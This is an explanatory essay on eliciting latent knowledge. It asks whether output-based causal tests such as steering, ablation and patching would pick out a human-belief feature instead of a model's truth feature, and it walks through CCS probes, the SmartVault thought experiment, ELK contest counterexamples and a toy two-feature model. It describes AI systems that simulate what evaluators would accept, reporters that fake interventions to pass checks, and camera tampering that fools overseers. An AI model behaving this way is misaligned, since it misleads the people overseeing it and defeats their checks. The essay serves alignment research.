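# Why output-based causal tests may select a human-simulation feature over a truth feature

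## What it means for a model to use a truth feature

Large language models are neural networks trained first to predict the next word in a large body of human writing and then, in most cases, on ratings that people give to their answers. Neither stage rewards truth as such. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* that a model trained to imitate people may reproduce their errors, and that one trained on ratings may produce errors the raters cannot detect. Several research groups have therefore looked inside the network for what the model itself computes to be true.

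A search for a truth feature can turn up more than one candidate. A capable model may have a truth feature, which tracks what the model itself computes to be true, and a human-belief feature, which tracks what people would say or believe is true. One proposed causal test alters each feature while the model runs and keeps the one whose alteration changes the answers. The objection is that if a model has learned to report what people would say, its answers may depend on the human-belief feature, and the test would then select that feature and discard the truth feature.

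### Reading and changing activations

A model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes them through many layers, each of which revises them. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, use the example prompt "New Orleans is in". A good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. By the last layer, the last token's activations must contain everything the model needs for that prediction.

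A model's activations are a list of several thousand numbers, or a point in a space with that many dimensions. A direction is a line in that space along which one can read or change a feature's value. For activations h and a direction v of length one, the reading is the dot product v·h, which gives the point's position along the line. A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to read a property from activations. To build one for truth, they run a few hundred statements of known truth value through the model, record the activations and fit a plane that separates the true statements from the false ones. The candidate direction is perpendicular to that plane. The probe has no access to the prompt, and Herrmann and Levinstein compare using it to inferring from a brain scan whether a person thinks a claim is true.

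Probes only read features, so researchers have to change a feature to find out what depends on it. Steering, one of three common ways to do this, adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs, so that h becomes h + αv. Li and colleagues steered with a truth direction in 2023 and made models more truthful, according to the summary in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026).

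Ablation removes the component of the activations h along a direction v. The new activations are h − (v·h)v, so the reading along v is zero for every input. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes how Elazar and colleagues found a property's direction with a linear probe, removed it, and measured how much the model's performance changed.

Patching replaces a model's activations, or only their component in a subspace, with those from another input. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) applies patching to short stories in which characters fill cups with drinks. Inserting activations from a second story while the model reads the first changes the model's answer about what a character believes.

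Under the output-based causal test, a feature counts as used only if steering, ablating or patching it changes the model's answers.

### Truth-like directions without labels

An ordinary truth probe needs statements that somebody has marked true or false, which is a problem if the aim is to learn things from the model that people do not know. Burns and colleagues tried to do without the marks. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), exploits the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. For each yes-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", they wrote one text that ends in "Yes" and one that ends in "No", and recorded the activations for both. They subtracted the average activation of each group, so that the probe could not succeed merely by telling the two words apart. Then they trained a linear probe to give the two texts probabilities of being true, p⁺ and p⁻,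 by minimising

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could minimise this term alone by outputting 0.5 for everything, so the second term penalises that. The formula uses neither labels nor the model's outputs.

CCS classified 71.2 per cent of items correctly, averaged over five models, compared with 67.2 per cent for asking the models directly and 83.7 per cent for a probe with access to labels. The average excludes a sixth model that had been trained on most of the test datasets. When Burns and colleagues began the prompt with wrongly answered questions, UnifiedQA's direct answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent correct, while the accuracy of CCS held steady. So the direction CCS finds does more than track the model's output. This doesn't establish that it is the model's own view of the truth, and Burns and colleagues concede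 that CCS "just finds a direction in representation space that attains high accuracy".

Nothing in the formula is specific to truth. Many people would answer yes to the question "Do people use only ten per cent of their brains?" A probe that tracks popular belief might therefore give the "Yes" text 0.95 and the "No" text 0.05, which makes the first term zero and the second 0.0025. A probe that tracks the truth would swap the two numbers and get the same score. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that properties such as "most Westerners believe this sentence" are as consistent under negation as truth is, or nearly so.

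In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (2023), Fabien Roger measured how many directions of this kind CCS could find. Roger ran the method twenty times, each time requiring the new direction to be orthogonal (at right angles) to all the earlier ones. Average accuracy declined only slightly across the runs. Even random, untrained probes reached about 75 per cent on some easy datasets, partly because the scoring reverses a probe's answers if most of them are wrong.

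Twenty directions need not be twenty features, however. Burns replied that if true and false statements form two well-separated clusters in a high-dimensional space, many planes will pass between them, and the resulting probes may all sort statements similarly. Roger also found that ablating the difference between the average true and average false activations reduced accuracy to chance. This doesn't settle the dispute, because once the two groups share an average, a linear probe has little basis for separating them, however many features contributed to the difference. Settling it would require a set of questions on which the candidate features lead to different answers.

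Roger found that ablating the CCS direction in UnifiedQA lowered the accuracy of the next CCS probe only from 92 per cent to 91, so nearly all the information about truth was still there. This is a practical problem for causal tests, because a model whose answers stay the same after such an ablation may be using the information that remains.

Burns expected a capable model to represent so few truth-like features that a little extra information would identify its beliefs among them. The two main candidates are what a human would say and what the model believes, and Burns proposed separating them with questions that people cannot answer. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) provides some evidence that a model can represent both. It describes probes that classify a claim in a short story from the main character's point of view and, separately, from the model's all-knowing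 point of view. A character who has missed part of the plot is only roughly comparable to a person who rates a model's answers, but in both cases the network has to represent someone's belief separately from the facts.

The truth feature and the human-belief feature would be hard to tell apart on most datasets, because researchers build datasets from questions whose answers people know. The informative cases are disagreement items, questions on which the two features give different answers.

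### Why researchers want a causal test

A probe can read information that the model does not use. Activations carry a great deal of information about the input, some of it a by-product of other computation, and a classifier with thousands of numbers as input will often find a pattern that plays no part in producing the answer. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe this distinction in terms of causal inference. A probe establishes an association between activations and a concept, but measuring how the output would change if someone altered the concept's representation requires an intervention.

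Information can be easy to decode from a model and still have little influence on its output. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that in Qwen3 14B, one of the models it covers, a linear method could often recover which broader category a concept belongs to, but the directions it found had only weak control over the words the model predicted.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues looked for the same gap in a published truth probe in *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026). They instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a mid-sized open model, to judge factual statements wrongly. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features, drawn here from a set of 16,384. They ranked these features twice, by how closely each aligns with the probe's direction and by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False"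 is to each. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both lists. Ablating 16 features that ranked high on both flipped the model's answer on 13 per cent of statements, and ablating 54 flipped 27 per cent. Ablating equal numbers of features that only the probe relied on flipped about 6 per cent, and ablating random features flipped 1 per cent.

Part of this contrast follows from the design, because the team selected the shared features for their influence on the output. The contrast also narrowed, to 12 per cent against 8.5 per cent, when the team ranked the features on one half of the data and ablated them on the other. Still, the probe-only features changed the probe's reading about five times as much as the shared features did, as one would expect if they carry information that the probe uses and the model mostly does not.

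A feature can firmly control a model's answers without making them more correct. In a run of the experiment on 800 statements, 86 of the 90 flips went from "True" to "False", and the model's accuracy, which was 40 per cent under the instruction to deceive, did not rise.

Evidence like this makes causal influence a natural criterion for choosing among candidates. *MechELK* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses it explicitly. The method nudges the activations along a candidate direction and then against it, and compares the probabilities that the model gives to the correct answer. A direction whose score passes a threshold counts as a "genuine knowledge feature". This rule requires somebody to know the correct answer. Where nobody does, a researcher can instead count any change in the answer, or score the direction against the answer that human raters consider correct. The second option favours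 whichever direction moves the model towards the raters' opinion, which could well be the human-belief feature.

### Four requirements for a belief-like representation

A belief should do more than influence the output. Herrmann and Levinstein give four requirements for a representation to count as belief-like, and each can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy means the representation should be mostly right on questions where we expect the model to have true beliefs. Coherence means it should follow the rules of logic and probability, give the same result for a sentence and its paraphrase, and extend to compound sentences such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Uniformity means the same decoding method should work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Use means the model should "tend to use the identified representations in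 a role appropriate for belief" when determining its output.

Herrmann and Levinstein require all four conditions together because any one alone would count too many representations as beliefs. Azaria and Mitchell got good results from probes trained only for accuracy, but when Levinstein and Herrmann, in earlier work, added negated sentences to a dataset of common facts, the accuracy of those probes fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent. CCS relies mainly on coherence, which popular belief can also satisfy. Use alone is also not enough. Herrmann and Levinstein observe that true beliefs help a deceptive model deceive, just as they help a truthful model tell the truth, though the two models behave quite differently. Without knowing what a model uses its beliefs for, we can't predict how its output should change when someone alters them.

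Much therefore depends on the words "in a role appropriate for belief", which an example from the same paper illustrates. A model is asked what to take on a rainy walk and recommends an umbrella. When the researcher pushes the representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, the model recommends a newspaper instead. Its advice gets worse in just the way a false belief would make it worse. An output-based causal test requires only that the answer change. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), a paper on emotion in language models, calls such evidence a "weak, role-neutral form of use". It establishes that a representation has effects but leaves open which role the representation plays.

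Accuracy can supply some of the evidence that the causal test lacks, even with very few trusted labels, provided the labels are for questions on which the two features disagree. Labels for questions on which they agree cannot distinguish them, however many there are. Suppose the truth feature is right on 90 per cent of the disagreements. Because the questions are yes-no, the human-belief feature is right on the other 10 per cent. Each independent label then multiplies by nine the odds that the candidate it matches is the truth feature, so three labels matching the same candidate multiply the odds by 729.

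The obstacle is the source of the labels. Herrmann and Levinstein stress that testing accuracy requires settled, unambiguous facts, and that on any usable dataset truth will coincide with properties like "the scientific community accepts this". Labels on common misconceptions can rule out a feature that tracks lay opinion, but a feature that tracks expert opinion will still pass. On questions that experts can't answer either, there may be no labels. The model may also do poorly on those questions, and if its truth feature is right only half the time, labels can't help identify which feature is which.

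### The argument in premises

The case against choosing by causal influence alone can be set out as follows.

1. An output-based causal test finds the features from which the model computes its answers.
2. Training may produce a model that gives the answers people would give, or would accept, even where it computes that something else is true.
3. Such a model may compute its answers from its human-belief feature.
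4. In that case the test selects the human-belief feature, and rejects a truth feature that has no effect on the answers.

The claim about training has the firmest support. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a system that answers questions about the weather from a station's report. The developers have the same report and can check answers about temperature or rainfall, but no instrument recorded the sunshine, so their feedback cannot depend on it directly. The system might give its best guess about everything, or it might be a human simulator, which gives whatever answer the developers would evaluate as true. Either kind of system earns full marks in training as long as the developers' evaluations are correct.

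Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce the honest system, even if the feedback is perfect. The theorem does not establish how often training will go wrong, and they also show that correct feedback can, under certain circumstances, give a system an incentive to answer honestly.

The third premise is more open to dispute, because it concerns the model's internal wiring and not just its behaviour. Consider two models that both give the answers people expect. The first computes what is true, uses that to compute what a person would believe, and outputs that belief. Its truth feature is upstream, meaning that it affects the answers through the human-belief feature. Altering the truth feature will often change the answers, so a simple causal test may well keep both features. The second model computes the two features in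 parallel and answers from the human-belief feature alone. Steering or ablating its truth feature leaves the answers unchanged, so the test discards it. The argument applies in full only to the second model. It applies to the first only if the researcher keeps whichever feature has the larger effect and that is the human-belief feature.

The causal test assumes that the model reports what it believes, though its users seldom say so. If the assumption holds, the answer path (the chain of computation from the input to the stated answer) runs through the truth feature, and looking for the feature that changes the answers is a sensible way to find it. Otherwise, the same procedure finds the feature for whatever the model reports instead. The test's reliability therefore depends largely on how often today's models say what they believe.

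*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) compares the probabilities that models state with the decisions they make in three settings (screening for kidney disease, the bluffing game Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments). For the most capable models, a single underlying state was enough to reconstruct behaviour across 16 prompts with high fidelity, and the stated probabilities were fairly good measures of belief. This is evidence against a model that says one thing and acts on another. It is weaker evidence against a model that both speaks and acts on a prediction of what people believe, since such a model would be just as consistent. To distinguish that model from an honest one, the tasks would have to include disagreement items where decisions based on the truth turn out better.

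## The SmartVault: answers computed from what a person would see

The clearest case of a model that answers by predicting human belief is hypothetical. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond with many sensors and actuators. The actuators are too complicated for the owner to operate, so an AI system does it. The core of the system is a predictor, a network that takes the first part of a camera's video and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the rest of the video. People judge whether the predicted videos look good. The system learns to predict those judgements, searches through many action sequences, and carries out one whose predicted video looks good.

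The video can look fine even when the outcome is bad. Some action sequences might replace the diamond with a fake, or make the camera keep showing a diamond after a thief has taken it. The owner, who sees only the video and a list of incomprehensible actions, would approve them. But the predictor probably could not have predicted the misleading video unless its computation reflected the tampering, so the information the owner needs is somewhere inside the network. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training the network to report it.

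### Two ways to answer the same question

Christiano and colleagues begin with the obvious method, which is to add a second output, called the reporter, to the predictor. The reporter reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on questions about scenes where people can be confident of the answer. A weak AI operates the vault in these scenes, and if it tampers with a sensor, it does so clumsily. They hope the reporter will also answer correctly about scenes that nobody can follow.

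To work out what kind of reporter training might produce, "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" supposes that the predictor and the owner each reason with a Bayes net. This is a set of variables joined by arrows, with probabilities for each variable given the variables that point to it. The predictor's net might have a variable for what occupies each point in space, while the owner's might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack".

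One possible reporter, the direct translator, looks up which points the diamond occupies, checks which of the owner's descriptions those points fall under, and answers accordingly. The other, the human simulator, takes only the actions and the two parts of the video from the predictor, reproduces the inference a person would make from them, and gives the resulting answer.

In this example, the predictor's variable for the diamond is the truth feature, and the simulated person's variable for the diamond is the human-belief feature. The variables match the features exactly, but only because the thought experiment stipulates that they do. A scene with successful tampering is a disagreement item.

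Christiano and colleagues also write both reporters as short programs for a simpler world, the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. The predictor keeps a probability distribution over complete histories of the grid. The inhabitants see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and think in terms of objects that move or flicker. If someone asks whether an object is at a certain place, the translator adds up the probabilities of all histories that have the object's cell pattern there. The simulator converts each history into cell counts, computes what an inhabitant would infer from them, and averages the results. Two histories with the same counts therefore lead to the same answer from the simulator, even if their individual cells differ.

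### Why training does not separate them

People can tell what happened in every training scene, so the two reporters give the same answers and have the same loss (the error that training minimises). Which one emerges then depends on which is easier for the training procedure to find. The simulator can be simpler than the translator, even though it needs a whole model of human reasoning and the translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms. The human model has a fixed size, while the definitions get longer as the predictor's model of the world gets more detailed. In the Game of Life, the translator must store each object's pattern cell by cell. For large enough objects, this takes more space than the inhabitants' rules about how objects behave.

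Predictable labelling errors give the simulator a further advantage. Suppose people answer 10,000 training questions and get 20 wrong in ways that could be predicted from the video. The translator gives the true answer to every question and so disagrees with 20 labels, while the simulator reproduces the 20 mistakes and matches every label. Unpredictable slips, such as pressing the wrong button, count equally against both.

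Christiano and colleagues suggest that developers could penalise an answer only when people are confident that another is clearly better, use an AI critic to point out how a label might be mistaken, or discard the few examples that most favour the simulator. They expect such measures to help a lot, but think the more fundamental obstacle is that the two reporters perform equally well on perfect data.

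Labels from someone better informed would help distinguish the translator from a simulation of the observer. Suppose people could find a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software, and a human operator secretly exploits number 9. An observer who thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 would see no sign of tampering. If the operator supplies the labels, the simulation gets this scene wrong and the translator gets it right. However, a reporter that simulates a more thorough person, who checks all hundred weaknesses, also gets it right. That reporter fails only when the tampering exploits something no person understands, and nobody can label those scenes. Labels for truth probes have the same limitation.

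The SmartVault example shows that a network could become a human simulator after ordinary training, answering from a human-belief feature, but not how often this happens. Christiano and colleagues reject a training method as soon as they can describe one plausible network on which it fails, even if that network is improbable.

### The causal test in the vault

Let D be 1 if the diamond is in the vault and 0 if it is gone, and let V be 1 if the predicted video shows a diamond. While the camera works, V = D. After successful tampering, V = 1 regardless of D. The translator's answer is D. A person believes what the video shows, so the human-belief feature and the simulator's answer both equal V.

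The table gives the results of changing one variable and recomputing everything that depends on it.

| Scene | Variable changed | Direct translator's answer | Human simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera works | Diamond (D) | Changes | Changes |
| Camera works | Human belief | Stays the same | Changes |
| Camera hacked | Diamond (D) | Changes | Stays the same |
| Camera hacked | Human belief | Stays the same | Changes |

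When the camera works, removing the diamond changes the predicted video to show an empty pedestal, which changes the simulator's answer. The truth feature is therefore upstream of the answer, because the diamond affects the video, the video affects the human-belief feature, and that feature affects the answer. The hacked scene is the only one where changing the diamond has no effect on the answer.

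This limits the argument against the causal test, as any upstream truth feature does. The test still selects the human-belief feature over the truth feature if the researcher keeps only the feature with the more consistent effect, since the human-belief feature changes the simulator's answer in every scene. The same happens if the researcher tests only on disagreement items of this kind. How much the two effects differ in size depends on the strength of each link in the chain.

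Even in the hacked scene, a truth feature can affect the answer to a question about something else. Suppose a thief has taken the diamond and the camera still shows it. If a researcher changes the predictor's variable for tampering so that the camera works again, the predicted video shows an empty pedestal and the simulator's answer about the diamond becomes "no". But its answer to "Has anyone tampered with the camera?" is "no" before and after the change, because neither video gives a viewer reason to suspect tampering. The truth feature for tampering would fail a causal test on the tampering question, even though it controls the answer about the diamond. A test that uses only the matching question can therefore miss an upstream truth feature.

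The result also depends on where the researcher intervenes. If the researcher changes D after the network has computed the video, V keeps its old value and D seems to have no effect in any scene. The equivalent mistake in a language model is to steer a truth feature at a layer after the one where the model computes the human-belief feature from it. An upstream truth feature would then look the same as a parallel one, so finding no effect at a single layer is weak evidence that the features are parallel.

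Christiano and colleagues briefly note that a search for a neuron representing the diamond's presence might instead find one representing "human thinks there is a diamond". They suggest that this neuron's relationships to other neurons might rule it out. This would work in the vault, because the diamond variable affects the video, which in turn affects the human-belief feature. They are less hopeful about networks in which a familiar concept is a very complicated function of the internal state, because a complicated enough interpretation can appear to show the structure researchers are looking for even when the network lacks it.

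One might instead look for a reporter whose answers respond to the predictor's internal state even when the video stays the same. Several entrants proposed rewarding this sensitivity in a 2022 contest run by the Alignment Research Center, which devised the thought experiment. The Center's *ELK prize results* gives a simple counterexample. A reporter could use the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the many situations that a viewer would consider consistent with the video. Its answers would vary with the internal state, including the part that represents the diamond, without conveying what happened to the diamond. So a truth feature can change the answers without playing the role of a belief in producing them.

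### What would count as knowing

A defender of the causal test can reply that a feature with no effect on anything is not knowledge. Christiano and colleagues give this reply some support. They do not define knowledge, but they list informal criteria that, if all are met, strongly suggest that a network gave one answer while knowing that another was better.

Several of the criteria concern the question. It must be unambiguously about something in the world, such as the diamond's location, and its two answers must be very different. That thing must have observable effects that people roughly understand, and the network must be able to predict how people talk about it. It must also matter to the network's task, so that changing it would have changed the best output.

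The remaining criteria are causal. Some feature of the network's computation must be robustly correlated with the thing in question, and this correlation must cause the network to achieve a lower loss. The same feature must also lower the loss on the input where the network gives the wrong answer.

The loss here includes the error on the network's original task, which for the predictor is predicting video. If a researcher ablated the diamond variable, the predicted videos would get worse whenever the camera works, whichever reporter was attached. The defender is therefore right that the network must use a truth feature for something, but ablating it may change the predictions and not the answers to questions. A causal test that measured the model's performance on tasks other than answering questions would be more likely to detect the feature.

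Such a test runs into trouble when the video is the same whether or not the diamond is gone, because representing the tampering then improves the prediction of that video but representing the theft does not. This makes the criterion about the particular input hard to apply to the diamond, even though the diamond is a central example of what the owner wants to know about. Christiano and colleagues state that their criteria are not necessary conditions.

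In a language model, a feature that tracks what people believe also helps predict what they write. A test that measures each feature's effect on loss would therefore probably keep both this feature and the truth feature, without showing which is which.

### Penalising late computation

The order in which a network computes things might distinguish the two reporters. The predictor computes the predicted video last, and the simulator depends on it, while the translator can use the earlier variables from which the predictor derives it. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider penalising a reporter for depending on "downstream" variables. The penalty is the total computation needed to produce the activations that the reporter reads, plus the reporter's own computation, since the reporter could otherwise read the raw input and redo the predictor's work.

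Suppose a robber steals the diamond behind a screen that shows a picture of it, and the screen rips later. The translator can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has computed the theft. The simulator cannot answer until the predictor has also computed whether the rip will be visible on camera, so its penalty is larger.

In the SmartVault counterexample, a robber first hacks the camera so that it will always show the diamond, then carries out the theft only if nobody can detect it. At the time of the hack, the predictor has not yet computed whether the theft will happen, but it can already establish that no viewer will think the diamond was stolen. A reporter could save computation by answering "yes" as soon as it finds either that the diamond will be safe or that people will think so. If this shortcut ever helps during training, the penalty may favour a reporter that uses it.

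Several contest entrants proposed variants, such as limiting how many of the predictor's activations the reporter may read. According to the Alignment Research Center, almost the same counterexample applies if the reporter can choose which activations to read, because determining what a person will believe may require fewer activations than determining what is true.

The patient robber also changes the result of the causal test. The reporter computes its answer before the predictor computes whether the theft happens, so changing that later variable cannot affect the answer. The truth feature is now parallel to the answer path, and the test rejects it. But if the theft leaves no trace in the video, computing whether it happened would do little to help a predictor trained only on video. The network would have a truth feature only if the theft affected something else it had to predict. This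 is more plausible for a language model, whose training text covers many consequences of the same fact, than for a network with a single camera.

### Interventions defined by the reporter

Abram Demski's prize-winning proposal in the contest uses interventions in a more demanding way. *ELK Thought Dump*, Demski's 2022 post relating ELK to ideas from philosophy, discusses truth tracking, the view that a belief counts as knowledge only if the believer would not have held it had it been false. The contest proposal applies a similar standard to a reporter's answers.

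Somebody takes an ordinary scene and a question, and specifies a different answer, such as that the diamond is gone. A search finds the smallest change to the predictor's internal state that makes the reporter give this answer, and the predictor recomputes everything downstream of the change. The reporter then answers various other questions about the altered scene, and a person judges whether the answers are plausible.

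A translator should do well, because the smallest change that makes it report a missing diamond should be one that represents a missing diamond, with the appropriate consequences for everything else. A human simulator will struggle if the person asks for a missing diamond and an unchanged video. It computes its answers from the video and the actions alone, so it can't switch to reporting a missing diamond unless one of them changes.

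Demski's procedure is stricter than an output-based causal test because it also checks whether the other answers change sensibly. It therefore comes closer to Herrmann and Levinstein's requirement that a representation play "a role appropriate for belief".

The Alignment Research Center gives two counterexamples. In one, the reporter is not local, meaning its answer to a question does not depend on any fixed set of the predictor's variables. A predictor might store its picture of the world as a list of sentences in an internal language, with each sentence's position depending on the order in which the predictor derived them. There would then be no fixed location to edit to remove the diamond. Steering along a single direction similarly assumes that the same line in activation space carries the feature for every input.

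The other counterexample is a reporter that fakes the interventions. It monitors one small part of the predictor's state as a signal. While the signal looks normal, the reporter behaves as a human simulator. If the signal has been altered, the reporter decodes the alteration as a description of the requested scenario and gives the answers a person would expect in that scenario. Altering the signal is a much smaller change than constructing a realistic theft, so the search for the smallest change selects it, and the answers pass every check.

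A reporter would probably acquire such a code only if its training rewarded passing the test. For a language model never trained against a causal test, non-locality is the more serious concern. A milder form of the faking problem remains, because the smallest change that reverses an answer may work through something other than the feature the researcher had in mind.

The Alignment Research Center later turned to methods that look for differences in how a prediction comes about. Its *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* describes a search for training strategies that rely only on sensor tampering being a different mechanism from the one that normally produces predictions. In the vault, the predicted picture of a diamond normally depends on the real diamond, but after the hack it does not. Detecting that change would not require anyone to identify the truth feature, but it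 would require a way to state why the network normally predicts a diamond. The center acknowledged in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* that it did not yet have an adequate notion of such an explanation.

### The problem in causal influence diagrams

Friedl and colleagues formalized ELK in June 2026 using causal influence diagrams, which are graphs whose arrows show what depends on what. The diagrams use separate symbols for facts about the environment, an agent's decisions and the rewards it receives. An arrow into a decision means the agent has that information when it decides. If a fact is hidden from the developers, no arrow leads directly from it to the training reward.

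An answer is honest if it is the most probable one under the agent's own model of the world. An agent is robustly capable if it behaves optimally under every change in its circumstances. The human simulator becomes an evaluation simulator, because the evaluator may be a mechanism rather than a person.

One of their examples is an agent that judges whether code is correct, trained on labels from a human engineer. A reward for being correct and a reward for agreeing with the engineer favour the same behaviour on code that the engineer can assess reliably, but opposite answers on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to find. The proof of their impossibility theorem generalises this case. It assumes that the evaluator would make mistakes outside training and that the training strategy is indifferent between capable agents.

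The theorem applies only to indifferent strategies, and a strategy can instead favour one agent over another that behaves identically in training. Penalties on a reporter's internal computation, such as the one for depending on downstream variables, are meant to favour the honest agent in this way. Friedl and colleagues do not rule out such penalties, and they leave feedback based on a network's internals to future work.

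Their result on imperfect evaluators is stronger. They call a mistake learnable if, on some training distribution, the best guess about the truth given the agent's information differs from the best guess about the evaluator's verdict. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes, every robustly capable agent is dishonest. This formalizes the example of 20 predictable errors among 10,000 labels. The result applies to agents that behave optimally, so a real system that is slightly less than optimal might still answer honestly.

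The proof also supports the idea that one model can contain both features. It relies on Richens and Everitt's theorem that a robustly capable agent must have learned a nearly accurate causal model of its environment. An evaluation simulator therefore has the right belief but gives a different answer. However, Friedl and colleagues define an agent by how it behaves in each set of circumstances, and they assume that it shares the developers' variables. Two networks that give the same answers everywhere count as the same agent, even if one has an upstream truth feature and the other a parallel one, so distinguishing them requires an experiment on the activations.

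## A two-feature model worked through in numbers

The argument is easier to check in a model small enough to calculate by hand. The model below adds up two features, and its numbers are invented. Real networks have far more features and do not simply add them up.

The model answers yes-no questions. Let t be +1 if the model computes that the answer is yes and −1 if it computes that the answer is no. Let b be +1 or −1 in the same way for what people would say. Each is +1 on half of the questions. The activations are

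h = t·u + b·v

where u and v are directions of length one at right angles to each other. The answer depends on a score, g·h, in which g stands for everything the later layers do to the activations. The model answers yes if the score is positive and no if it is negative.

### The parallel case

If g·u = 0 and g·v = 1, the score is t(g·u) + b(g·v) = b, so the model always gives the answer people would give, like the human simulator in the SmartVault. A probe along u still recovers t exactly, because u·h = t.

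Steering along u gives a score of g·(h + αu) = b for any strength α, while steering along v gives b + α. On a question where people would say yes, steering along v with α = −0.5 lowers the score from 1 to 0.5 and leaves the answer unchanged, while α = −1.5 changes it to no. Ablating u leaves b·v and a score of b. Ablating v leaves t·u and a score of zero, which favors neither answer. An output-based causal test therefore selects the human-belief feature and rejects the truth feature.

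Real models also contain information that steering cannot exploit. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) covers 24 families of binary concepts and reports that steering has no effect on concepts that are present in the activations but not aligned with the model's output projection, which turns activations into word scores. These failures match g·u = 0 only loosely, because the paper attributes some of them to nonlinearly encoded concepts, which have no single direction like u.

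A model might also rely slightly on the truth feature. If g·u = 0.5, the score has size 1.5 where t and b agree and 0.5 where they differ, and it always has the same sign as b. Reversing t shifts the score by 1 on every question but changes no answers. A researcher could therefore detect this influence by recording the score, but not by counting changed answers.

### Directions fitted to correlated data

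The researcher has to estimate u and v from examples. A common estimate is the difference of means, which is the average activation over items labelled true minus the average over items labelled false.

Suppose t and b agree on a share p of the items used for fitting. Among items with t = +1, b is +1 on a share p and −1 on the rest, so its average is 2p − 1. The average activation for these items is u + (2p − 1)v, and for items with t = −1 it is the negative of that. The difference of means for truth is therefore proportional to u + (2p − 1)v. By the same reasoning, the difference of means for human belief is proportional to v + (2p − 1)u. Dividing each vector by its length, √(1 + (2p − 1)²), allows a fair comparison of how far one unit of steering moves the score.

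| Share of fitting items on which t and b agree | Effect of the direction fitted to t | Effect of the direction fitted to b |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

At p = 0.95 the two fitted directions are only 6 degrees apart, although u and v are at right angles. Both directions pass the causal test, and a noisy experiment could easily fail to tell 0.67 from 0.74. Yet the truth feature in this model has no effect on anything. At p = 1 the two sets of labels are identical, so fitting to either gives the same direction. Jayabahu (2026) calls this "perfect aliasing" in *The Truth Was Never Gone*.

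So a truth direction that passes the causal test is weak evidence that the model uses its truth feature. Tiwari and colleagues ablated the whole direction of a published truth probe and changed the model's judgement on 18.1 per cent of statements, compared with 0.7 per cent for random features. This effect is causal, but it would also be unsurprising in a model that answers from human belief, if people are right about most of the probe's training statements.

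Ablating either fitted direction nearly eliminates the score when t and b agree but barely changes its size when they disagree. At p = 0.95, ablating the truth-fitted direction changes the score's size from 1 to about 0.06 on agreement items and to 1.05 on disagreement items. Ablating the belief-fitted direction leaves sizes of 0.05 and 0.94, respectively. Both fitted directions lie close to u + v, whereas the activations on disagreement items lie along u − v, so ablation removes almost nothing from them. A researcher who fits directions on ordinary facts and then ablates them on disagreement items could conclude that neither feature matters.

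### Better probes do not settle it

The difference of means, Δμ, doesn't account for how widely the activations spread within each group. A standard correction multiplies it by the inverse of the within-group covariance matrix Σ, giving Σ⁻¹Δμ. This reduces the weight on directions along which items with the same label vary a lot.

In the small model, items with the same t vary only along v, with a variance of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 when p = 0.95. With random noise of variance 0.01 added in every direction, the corrected direction is proportional to u/0.01 + 0.9v/0.20, or 100u + 4.5v. This is nearly the true u, so the corrected direction is a better probe. It is worse for steering, because one unit along it moves the score by 0.045, compared with 0.67 before the correction.

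Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found this pattern in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. They compared the steering effects of a series of directions, ranging from a covariance-adjusted direction to the plain difference of means, at strengths that equally disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text. For truthfulness, the best probe direction shifted the model's preference for true answers only 21 to 64 per cent as much as the difference of means did.

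The truth probe may have dropped a human-belief feature that had been changing the answers, but the same result could occur without such a feature. If only truth affected the answers and its direction overlapped with some source of irrelevant variation, the best probe would tilt away from that variation, and pushing along the tilted direction would then change truth less. Sadeghi and Becker explain their truthfulness result in roughly this way. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need to measure how pushing along the difference of means changes the output of a separately fitted human-belief probe.

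Training a classifier to perfect accuracy doesn't guarantee a direction that contains only the truth feature, either. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe can use a correlated feature even when the right feature alone would classify every example correctly. Their proof concerns max-margin classifiers, which put the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. Suppose the truth feature is three times as strong on disagreement items, so that the activations are ±(3u − v) there and ±(u + v) elsewhere. Probes along u and u + v both classify every item correctly. With the first, the nearest items are at distance 1 from the boundary; with the second, every item is at distance 1.41. Max-margin training therefore yields the second probe, which gives the two features equal weight.

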